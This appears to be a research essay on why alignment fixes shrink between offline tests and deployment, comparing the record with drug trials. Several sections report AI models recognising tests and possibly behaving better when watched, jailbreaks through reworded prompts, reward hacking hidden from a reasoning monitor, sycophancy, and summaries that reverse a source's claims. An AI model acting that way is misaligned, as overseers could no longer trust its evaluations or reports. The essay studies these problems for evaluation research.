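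In causal inference, the study of how to learn about causes from data, a result is transportable if researchers can work out what it would be in a new population without repeating the experiment there. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the example of a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to apply in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, its effect in New York is

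$$P^*(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here *do(x)* means giving the treatment, *y* is the outcome, *z* is age, and the asterisk marks New York. Researchers weight the result for each age group in Los Angeles by the size of that group in New York.

A chatbot developer could do the same with conversation length. Suppose a fix cuts flattery from 10% to 5% of replies in short conversations, but only from 30% to 27% in long ones. If 80% of replies in a test come from short conversations, flattery falls by 33%, from 14% to 9.4%. If only 40% of replies in production come from short conversations, it falls by 17%, from 22% to 18.2%.

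This calculation requires the effect of the fix on each type of conversation and the share of each type in live traffic. It also requires good reason to believe that the fix works as well on each type in live traffic as it does in the test. That belief can be wrong if conversations are sorted by a feature, such as length, that is only a stand-in for what matters. For instance, long conversations might be mostly about programming in the test but mostly about personal problems in live traffic. The calculation would then be wrong even with accurate data on length.

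Pearl and Bareinboim also discuss cases in which the treatment changes *z* itself. A less flattering chatbot may lead users to argue more or leave sooner, so the developer needs to know the mix of conversations after the fix, which old logs don't contain. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly notes that what users type next may depend on the model's replies and the interface's design. An A/B test measures these reactions directly.

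Other differences between the test and the product matter too. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), the two must match in system, population, conditions, outcome and period, or the developer needs separate evidence to account for each difference. For example, a test of a bare model doesn't show how the model behaves with a system prompt.

### Tests drawn from production

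If a developer draws test prompts at random from recent traffic, the mix of inputs roughly matches deployment, and no prompt is included because a model once failed on it. This mostly removes two of the main causes of shrinkage. It may also be why OpenAI's simulations overstated improvement less than Challenging Prompts did. With Challenging Prompts, the median share of the measured gain that held up in deployment was only about 0.26.

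However, the low figure doesn't show the cause. If luck accounted for half of a measured gain and a change in the mix of inputs removed a third of the rest, the retained share would be 0.33 even without a Goodhart effect.

Gains can even grow in production if a fix works better on ordinary prompts than on hard ones. Suppose hard prompts are again 1% of traffic, and a fix cuts failures on them from 20% to 15% and on all other prompts from 0.1% to 0.02%. Failures would fall by 25% in a test of hard prompts but by 43% in production, for a retained share of 1.7.

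Research on medical AI suggests that the ranking of two methods carries over to new settings more reliably than their scores do. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) compared algorithms across four sets of prediction tasks from two hospital datasets. For any two sets, the algorithm that did better on one also did better on the other 76% to 92% of the time. In *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), by contrast, the prediction models that AI agents built kept nearly all of their score on some new groups of patients, but only 41% to 63% of it when predicting sepsis at a new hospital.

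Even a test drawn from production can mislead a developer who uses it to choose among many versions of a model or who trains a model against the test's grader. The test also needs to be very large to measure rare behaviours.

A practical compromise is to include extra hard prompts in the test, beyond their share of traffic, and then weight the hard and ordinary groups by their actual shares. The choice of weights can make a large difference. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of two large models would be more helpful. They identified the better model 54% of the time when they weighted every test question equally, and 78% of the time when they learned the weights from other models' results. They measured helpfulness with a reward model's score, so it is unclear how well the method would predict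 real users' preferences. Even with weighting, the test still needs many ordinary prompts, because a small side effect on those prompts can cancel the whole gain.

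## Experiments on the conditions that weaken a fix

In theory, a gain might shrink for several reasons, but developers need evidence to know which ones matter in practice. A controlled experiment can help by changing one condition, such as the language of a conversation, and keeping everything else the same.

A condition that makes a model behave worse doesn't necessarily weaken a fix. Suppose a fix cuts flattery from 20% to 10% of replies in short conversations. If long conversations double the rate for both the old model and the new one, flattery there falls from 40% to 20%, so the fix still halves the rate. If long conversations instead add 20 percentage points to both rates, flattery falls from 40% to 30%. That is a 25% reduction rather than 50%, so the retained share in long conversations is 0.5. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to measure the model with and without the fix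 under both conditions. Few experiments do this, and most take one finished model and show where it fails more often.

### Recognising a test

Williams and colleagues built a detector on GPT-5.2 that could tell standard tests from real conversations almost without error. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning during each task for two signs that it recognized a test: an explicit statement that its alignment was being tested, and reasoning about how someone would check or score the work, which they call metagaming.

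| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
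| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A test with a high detection rate can still give accurate results. The detector recognised nearly every AIME transcript, but recognising that a mathematics problem comes from a competition does little to help a model solve it. The results for scheming tests are more worrying, because a model could behave better when it detects that it is being watched. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 62% of the scheming tests and in about one in 800 real conversations. Williams and colleagues also found that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments.

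A before-and-after comparison is distorted when the new model recognises tests more often than the old one, which can happen between consecutive releases. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after each interaction, whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. If both models misbehaved in 20% of the tests they mistook for real use and in 5% of those they recognised, Opus 4.5 would fail 18.1% of the tests and Opus 4.6 would fail 13.2%. The developer would measure a 27% drop in failures, although the two models would behave identically with users.

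Models across the industry seem to be getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. If the model's behaviour on the same tests improved over that period, some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

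Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to check whether it recognises tests. Opus 4.6 identified far more tests than Opus 4.5 when asked, but mentioned them spontaneously in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The news site Forkast reports a similar fall between two OpenAI models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that a version of GPT-5.5 voiced awareness of alignment tests in 43% of samples, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%. Sol may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise as many and mention them less. Frequent mentions can also make results unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason.

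### Does recognition change behaviour?

OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. The best causal evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity so that it treats a situation as more or less like a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one in which such changes moved a model's output towards its behaviour in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites another, by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which the size and direction of the effect on safety-related behaviour differed between models.

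A model that recognises a test might behave well in order to pass, or behave badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. A developer who knows only that the model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether its score is too good or too bad.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect more simply in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, by changing what the prompt said about the situation. They gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests, first in their original form and then with one of several framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real.

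The first result is expected if models behave better when they know someone is testing them. The second complicates that explanation, since a reminder that the request was real made the models slightly more careful still. Perhaps any remark about the stakes makes a model more cautious. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are an optimistic upper bound on safety in deployment. Their data support this only if real requests resemble the original ones, which is plausible because people rarely say that their situation is real.

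The results also depended on how the researchers scored the answers. When a language model graded them, 21 of 140 comparisons between a framing and the original were statistically significant. When a program searched for keywords instead, only one was. The models were also worse at spotting tests when the format of the prompts no longer revealed their purpose. The best model scored 0.622, where guessing scores 0.5, and several that had done well before fell to about chance. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to be less resistant to reframing, with a rank correlation of −0.79, but this was the only significant result among 15 correlations between the study's measures.

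Whether a model recognizes a test can matter even if the model has no intention to deceive. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates models that have overfitted to the features of tests from models that use those features to pursue different aims in different settings. Both kinds behave the same way within a test, so the test can't tell them apart. Both have the same effect on how much of a gain users will see, but the difference matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know what else the model might do.

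Deployment simulation avoids most of the problem, as the low rates in the table show, but those rates are less reassuring because Williams and colleagues obtained them by having GPT-5.2 continue its own past conversations. In a real forecast, an unreleased model continues its predecessor's conversations, and the predecessor's earlier replies stay in the transcript. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Every model that judged the conversations found Claude Opus 4.5's the most natural. Replacing up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect. The differences were mainly between models from different companies, so they may matter little when GPT-5.4 continues a conversation with GPT-5.2, but they matter more when outsiders use one company's old chats to test another company's model.

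None of these experiments compared a fix's effect when the model recognised the test with its effect when it did not. They show that models often recognise tests and that this can change their behaviour, but not how much of any particular improvement disappears as a result.

### Changing the system around the model

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the behaviour of a finished product as

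$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where *B* is the behaviour that users see, *M* is the model, *S* is the surrounding system (such as prompts, tools, memory and the interface) and *C* is the context, including who the users are and what they are doing. They imagine two hospitals that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes the model's first answer straight to the doctor. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give both hospitals the same score.

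To see how much the surroundings matter, Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models in four set-ups. One was a plain chatbot. In the other three, the model had to ask clarifying questions first, propose a plan and wait for approval, or help the user check its answer by pointing out assumptions and uncertainties. This produced 180 transcripts, 15 for each combination of model and set-up. Two trained coders, who didn't know which set-up each transcript came from, scored it from 0 to 2 on how well the model helped the user check the answer.

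Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.42 to a perfect 2.00 when it was instructed to help users check its work. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every set-up, so the same instruction had no measurable effect. Llama 4 Scout's score changed little and was highest when the model ran as a plain chatbot.

This experiment measures a fix under different conditions if the instruction counts as the fix and the model as the condition. A company that developed the instruction on Claude and later moved its product to GPT-4o would have lost the whole benefit. This matters in practice because companies often switch the model behind a product. However, 15 transcripts per combination is a small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model. Helping users check an answer also differs from refusing dangerous requests or avoiding flattery, and nobody has shown that fixes for those behaviours depend as heavily on the model.

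The study also audited 16 well-known benchmarks and found that none measured whether an answer helps the user verify it. Only one gave any credit for letting the user steer how the model works. A developer could therefore make a product much worse in these respects without any of the 16 scores changing.

The paper's title claims more than a developer needs to worry about. An imperfect test of a model can still predict something useful about a product built on it, even though it can't prove how the product will behave, since someone could always build one that behaves differently. In Sheahan and Carroll's comparison of models from four companies, for instance, two very different tests ranked nearly every pair of models in the same order. Developers need to know how large the error is, and the best evidence on that comes from OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, where differences between the simulated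 and real software caused most of the largest errors.

### Changing the language

Developers do much of their testing in English, but their users write in many languages. Fukui (2026) reports in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that a safety instruction can have opposite effects in different languages. Iatrogenesis is the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

Each of the 1,584 simulations put ten characters, all played by a language model, in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 rounds, the scenario escalated from minor friction to sexual coercion and the punishment of anyone who resisted. Depending on the simulation, anywhere from none to all ten of the characters received an instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse to take part in harm, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under pressure.

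Fukui measured how badly each group behaved with an index made from three counts:

$$\text{index} = z(\text{private thoughts}) + z(\text{sexual content}) - z(\text{protective speech}).$$

Each *z* is a count rescaled to show how far it lies from the average. As more characters received the instruction, the index fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English but rose by 0.77 in Japanese. When Fukui extended the experiment to 16 languages, the instruction worked as intended in eight and had no effect or a harmful one in the other eight.

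The design suits the study of attrition because it compares results with and without the same fix in each language. The measurement is less convincing. The instruction tells characters to protect others, and the index improves when they use protective words, so part of the English gain could come from characters repeating the instruction's wording. The index also gets worse when characters write down private thoughts, which is as much a matter of style as of conduct. A program counted both features from keywords and punctuation.

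It is also unclear whether Japanese itself caused the reversal. The instruction was in English in every condition, so the Japanese groups received a mixture of languages. When Fukui repeated the experiment with three families of models, all of them showed the benefit in English, but not all showed the harm in Japanese. A developer can conclude only that a fix tested in English might backfire in Japan, and that testing the product in Japanese would be worthwhile.

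A fix can also weaken in a simpler way, by working less well in languages with little training data, and the evidence for this is older and more direct. Fukui cites a 2024 study by Yong and colleagues in which GPT-4's safeguards failed on 79% of harmful requests in such languages. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models may do much better. Anthropic now runs its refusal tests in seven languages. Production rates for each language would show how well these gains carry over, but Williams and colleagues report only overall rates.

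### Changing the form of a request

A model that has learned to decline a harmful request should also decline the same request in another form. Li, Sovrano and colleagues tested this in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) by artificially changing the form of prompts while keeping their meaning. They compared harmful answers with performance on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics.

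| Model | Harmful answers, original form | Harmful answers, altered form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The models' skills carried over to the new form much better than their refusals did. Gemini 3 Flash lost at most about seven percentage points on any of the three ability tests, and GPT-4.1 mini lost at most about ten, so confusion alone doesn't explain the drop in refusals.

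These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the safety training's effect carried over to the altered form, assuming that a model without such training would answer every harmful request in either form. On that assumption, Gemini's training removed 97.7% of harmful answers in the original form and 57% in the altered one, so about 0.58 of the effect carried over. By the same method, the figure is 0.30 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.88 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The differences between models suggest that some training methods generalise better than others, but the experiment can't show which.

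Li, Sovrano and colleagues wrote prompts in forms that almost no one uses with a chatbot, and the models needed preparation before they could handle these forms. The result is therefore relevant to attackers, who will try unusual inputs, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a user asks an ordinary question in slightly different words. It also comes from just 100 harmful prompts in a single public collection.

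### Longer conversations and pressure

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and Anthropic found sycophancy twice as often in real Claude conversations where the user pushed back. Neither finding comes from an experiment, so length and pushback may not be the cause. People who argue with a chatbot or talk to it for hours may also raise harder subjects.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios that put them under pressures they might meet in use. In one, a user whose business plan has a serious flaw claims experience at a well-known start-up programme, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism. A separate model graded each response from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest pass rate, at 90.0%, while Mistral Large 3 passed 42.8%. For 14 of the 24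 models, including the top three, the weakest category was robustness, which covers jailbreaks and other attempts to override the model's instructions.

The models failed under pressure, but the study has no matching scenarios without pressure, so its scores can't show whether pressure caused the failures. Its long conversations also can't be compared fairly with its short ones. In many scenarios, the simulated user escalates only if the model has already shown some weakness, so the longest conversations are with models that did badly at the start.

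Petrova and Burden compared the grader's scores with people's scores and found a strong correlation of 0.84. But when a model did badly, the people and the grader rarely pointed to the same faults, so the total score is more trustworthy than any explanation of it. People also rated the scenarios fairly realistic, at 4.1 out of 5.

Models that did well on one of the 37 behaviours in the study tended to do well on most others, and a single underlying factor accounted for 60% of the variation. Good behaviour may have a common source, in which case a fix for flattery might also help with honesty. However, the study compared different companies' models, and a company that invests heavily in safety will probably work on many behaviours at once. That would produce the same pattern even if each fix affected only its own target. About half of the variation in the factor also tracked the models' general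 ability.

None of these studies ran a convincing experiment, which would test a model before and after a fix on the same conversations, varying only their length or the user's insistence.

### Further training by customers

Many companies train a model further on their own examples (fine-tuning) so that it writes in their style or handles their type of document. Fine-tuning can undo some of the developer's safety training even when the examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely reduced a model's safety.

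*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews similar results. In one, researchers trained a version of Llama 2 on school mathematics problems, and its safeguards became weaker. A filter for harmful training data would not flag arithmetic exercises. A company that fine-tuned a model this way might not notice the loss either, since it would naturally test whether the model had improved at arithmetic, not whether it still refused to help with crimes.

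In more recent experiments by Li, Sovrano and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini gave no harmful answers to their ordinary prompts before they trained it further, and gave harmful answers 13.3% of the time afterwards. Some of their training material was itself harmful, though, so the experiments don't fairly represent what an honest customer would do.

Fine-tuning is the most firmly established of these conditions, because several groups have found the effect by comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning. How much it matters in practice is harder to judge, because much of the evidence comes from small or old open-weight models, and developers may have made newer ones more resistant. OpenAI's published production data doesn't show this either, because Williams and colleagues excluded the API and business accounts, where customised models would appear.

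### Gains that cause or hide another fault

A fix can hold but make another behaviour worse, and a developer who doesn't test for the second behaviour sees only the gain. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a side effect in summaries. A model trained not to spread falsehoods may have to summarise a document that contains one. The summary should report what the document says, with a warning if necessary, because a reader may need to know what a misleading article claims.

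The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one version and contradicted it in the other. Both versions presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The researchers measured the difference in faithfulness between the two versions, so a model that summarised everything accurately would score zero.

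Every model had a gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and summarised about two-thirds of the contradictory documents faithfully. Bigger models usually did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points with 70 billion.

Some of the models have published versions from several stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the problem arose. In Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the gap rose from 4.2 points after training on example answers to 31.2 points after training on preferences, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. On documents about sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share that stated the opposite of the source, without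 any sign of a change, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Preference training is therefore the most likely cause here, whereas *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that it added little to sycophancy. Safety training is probably not the whole cause, because a gap of about 20 points still appeared when Zahraei and colleagues repeated the training on their own model without any safety examples. Models may learn a general habit of correcting claims they classify as false.

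The side effect could inflate a safety score. A test that counts how often a model repeats false health claims would treat a reversed summary as a success, even though it misleads the reader about what the document said. Models also differ in how visible the fault is. On the sensitive documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the time but reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases. A refusal is annoying, but the user at least knows that something is missing.

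In the small training run at Google described earlier, pressure on the model's written reasoning taught it to hide its reward hacking. Google's report, as quoted by Cheng, also describes a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. In that run, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the result persuasive because it suggests that the pressure, rather than something else about the training, caused the change.

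In the published figures, the share of hacks that the model didn't mention more than tripled. If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, then unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. Mentioned hacks would then have fallen by only about 10%, even though use of the associated vocabulary fell by 61%. A monitor that searched for those words would have given a badly wrong estimate of the change.

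### Candidate predictors of attrition

The table also includes how a developer chooses test prompts, a predictor from OpenAI's forecasting data, because it is the only one that researchers can compare with production results for a whole series of changes. "Strength" refers to the evidence that a condition makes a fix lose its effect, which is often weaker than the evidence that the condition makes a model behave worse.

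| Condition | Main evidence | Strength as a predictor | Compared with production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chose test prompts because earlier models failed on them | Median retained share of about 0.26, against 0.72 when simulations on random conversations measured the same gains | Moderate | Yes, for three releases of one product |
| Model recognises the test | Near-perfect recognition of standard tests, with effects on behaviour that vary in size and direction | Weak to moderate | Only the recognition rates, not the fate of any fix |
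| Product differs from the tested system | One instruction worked perfectly on Claude Opus 4.7 and had no effect on GPT-4o | Moderate | Partly: software differences caused most of the largest forecasting errors for GPT-5.4 |
| Users write in another language | A safety instruction failed or backfired in eight of 16 languages, on a questionable index | Weak | No |
| Requests take an unfamiliar form | Harmful answers rose by 12 to 61 percentage points in three commercial models | Moderate for attackers, unknown for ordinary users | No |
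| Conversations are long | OpenAI's admission, but no controlled comparison by Petrova and Burden | Weak | Partly: OpenAI gave no figures |
| Users apply pressure | Many failures in Petrova and Burden's scenarios, with no pressure-free version | Weak | Partly: sycophancy was twice as common when real Claude users pushed back, but no one compared a fix |
| Customers train the model further | Several studies found weaker safeguards after harmless training | Strong for older open-weight models, uncertain for new ones | No |
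| Training rewards the absence of a visible sign | Google's run and its comparison run | Moderate, from one small experiment | No |
| Tests leave out a related behaviour | Unfaithful summaries became much more common after preference training | Strong for the side effect, but it doesn't predict the retained share | No |

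## How the record compares with drug development

Drug development is a natural comparison for alignment fixes because most drugs fail and researchers have data on those failures going back to the 1960s, but the comparison is easy to misuse. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reach the market. That rate includes drugs that no human had taken before the trials, whereas a fix in a released model has already passed its developer's tests.

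### From the laboratory to the market

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and in animals. If the results look good, it begins trials in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials test whether the drug works against a particular disease, and Phase III trials test it in larger groups and against existing treatments. The company then applies for approval, which in the United States comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After approval, the regulator continues to watch for harms that the trials missed.

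BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, published the standard count for 2011 to 2020. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), written for Citeline, which supplies BIO's data, extends the count to 2023. Two other counts use different methods: *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) and *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025).

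| Count | Years | Pass Phase I | Pass Phase II | Pass Phase III | Pass FDA review | Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIO | 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | 66.4% | 58.3% | 59.0%, including review | | 13.8% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | | | | | 14.3% |

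The first two overall figures are the product of their stage rates. Multiplying the stage rates of Wong and colleagues would give 23% instead of their overall figure, because they count a drug that has passed Phase I and is still in Phase II as a Phase I success, but leave it out of the overall figure since its outcome is unknown.

### Why the overall figures differ

Missing records explain part of the gap. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase I, 40 go on to Phase II, 20 to Phase III and 10 to approval, so the true success rate is 10%. Now suppose the database has no Phase II record for 10 of the 20 drugs that reached Phase III. An analyst would see 30 of 100 drugs enter Phase II, 10 of those 30 continue to Phase III, and 10 of 20 win approval. Multiplying these rates gives 5%, half the true figure.

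Wong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a drug seen in Phase III must have passed Phase II. When they used the multiplication method on the same data, they reported 6.9% instead of 13.8%, although the stage rates printed with the 6.9% figure multiply to 8.7%. The choice of method alone can change the result by more than a third.

Success rates also depend on whether a study counts drugs or the diseases they are tested against. If a company tests a drug against five diseases and gets it approved for one, that is one success in five when counting by disease, but one in one when counting by drug. BIO counts each disease separately, as do Wong and colleagues. When Wong and colleagues counted only each drug's main disease, the success rate rose to 21.6%. Schuhmacher and colleagues count each active ingredient once, and only at 18 large companies, whose rates ranged from 8% to 23%. Their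 14.3% is the average of those companies' rates. Dividing the total of 274 approvals by the total of 2,092 ingredients gives 13.1%.

The overall approval rate depends heavily on the mix of diseases. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4% of cancer programmes led to approval, compared with 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. Cancer accounted for 42% of all programmes, and without it the overall rate was 20.9%. If the industry moves into cancer research, its success rate will fall even if it gets no worse at treating any disease. Rates measured for chatbots in production can also shift when the mix of users' conversations changes.

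A falling success rate can also reflect better decisions. According to Chancellor, the share of drugs that pass Phase I fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, partly because companies now look for early signs of whether a drug works and drop weak candidates sooner. That explanation fits the fall in Phase III success rates less well. More recently, the health data company IQVIA (2026) reported that industry-wide rates were holding steady.

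*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reports an average drug failure rate of about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. About 77% of failures had biological causes, chiefly poor efficacy or safety. The rest were for commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons, so some of the failed drugs may have worked. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it, but the team registered its protocol before collecting the data.

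### The stage that matches a released fix

Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and then released one. The discarded versions correspond to drugs that fail in trials, and the released version to an approved drug. The two development processes as a whole match less closely, because AI developers often skip steps or change their order.

| Drug development | Closest step for an alignment fix | Main difference |
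|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | Experiments on small or open-weight models | A small model may be much more like the product than a mouse is like a person |
| Phases I and II | Red-teaming and tests of candidate versions | A developer can test many versions in days |
| Surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size | Score on an offline evaluation | Developers write their own tests and can change them |
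| Phase III | A/B test with ordinary users | A/B tests often measure what users like, and can miss harm |
| Approval | Decision to release | The developer usually makes the decision itself |
| Confirmatory trial after approval | Comparison of production rates before and after | Usually no one requires it |
| Safety monitoring | Monitoring of live traffic, and outside audits | Outsiders can't see the traffic |

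In OpenAI's forecasting study, production rates fell after seven of ten improvements on a test. The roughly ninefold gap between that 70% and BIO's 7.9% success rate for drugs is misleading, because the 7.9% includes every compound that failed on the way to approval, while the 70% leaves out every version that OpenAI rejected before release. A fair comparison would look at how drugs perform after approval, especially those that regulators approved on indirect evidence.

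### Surrogate endpoints and confirmatory trials

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. A cancer drug may shrink tumours, for example, without helping patients live longer or feel better. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases if they improve a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. An AI developer that releases a fix because it improved an offline evaluation relies on similar evidence.

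*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). Seven were still awaiting a final decision after a median of 6.3 years. Even if all seven later showed a benefit, the share would rise only to 59%.

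The standards behind the 70% for alignment fixes and the 43% for cancer drugs are too different to say which record is better. Liu and colleagues required a demonstrated benefit to patients, while the 70% counts any fall in a production rate, however small. Only two of the ten rates fell by clearly more than chance would explain, so the figure for alignment fixes is 20% by that stricter standard. Some of the other eight fixes may have worked even though the data couldn't confirm it, as may some cancer drugs whose trials never measured survival properly.

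The FDA gave regular approval to 29 of the 46 uses, although only 20 had shown a benefit to patients. One reason is that it often accepted another surrogate as confirmation. In a larger group of 48 uses that gained regular approval, 21 were approved because patients lived longer before their cancer worsened, and seven because tumours shrank. An AI developer runs a similar risk when it uses the same grader in training and in production.

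Regular approval also removes pressure to study a drug further. In *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024), Cliff warns that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it grants regular approval, because it then becomes harder to ensure further trials or withdraw the drug.

Counting each approval equally can hide how many people benefit. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received drugs for 90 uses while those uses had accelerated approval. About 45% took a drug for a use in which it extended survival, and 17% for a use that was later withdrawn. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the years of life gained. The benefits of alignment fixes may be just as uneven, since a fix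 that reduces a common fault by a tenth can help more users than ten fixes that eliminate rare faults. The share of fixes that hold up in deployment should therefore be reported with the number of bad replies that each fix prevented.

A delay in confirming an early result can be a warning sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer drug uses that eventually gained regular approval, and found that those with a large confirmed benefit tended to get it soonest. If AI developers behave similarly, a long wait for deployment figures should lower confidence in an improvement announced from lab tests. The inference is weaker for AI because a developer may never have intended to publish those figures.

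### Harms found after approval

A drug can keep its benefit and still turn out to cause harm. Downing and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2017 that 32% of the new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed a safety action.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 (69%) of the 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 later had a safety action. The median time from approval to a drug's first safety action was 2.2 years.

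Most of these actions were new warnings for doctors and patients. Only two drugs left the market for safety reasons, six received the FDA's most prominent warning, and four were the subject of a public safety notice. Together, these groups include at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%. A count of AI fixes with "problems after release" would also depend heavily on whether it included every newly documented limitation or only rollbacks.

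Drug regulators keep a separate record of side effects. The counterpart in alignment is another behaviour getting worse while the fix holds, which the retained share doesn't capture.

### From animals to people

The best-known figures for the earliest stage come from *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), which traced 281 treatments for at least ten years after the first animal study. Half reached some kind of human study, 40% reached a randomised trial, and 5% were approved. The true rates could be lower, because the paper drew its treatments from reviews of animal-to-human translation, and such reviews may be more common in fields where some treatments have succeeded.

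Results also became less favourable as studies became more rigorous. For 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each, 79% of animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of human studies and 50% of randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% "concordance" between animal and human results. This means that human studies of a treatment were 0.86 times as likely to be positive as animal studies of it, not that 86% of treatments that worked in animals also worked in people.

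The individual cases they describe have close parallels in alignment testing:

- Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. A fix tested only in short, simple conversations has the same weakness.
- In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. An offline evaluation can likewise catch a problem at an earlier point in a conversation than real users reach.
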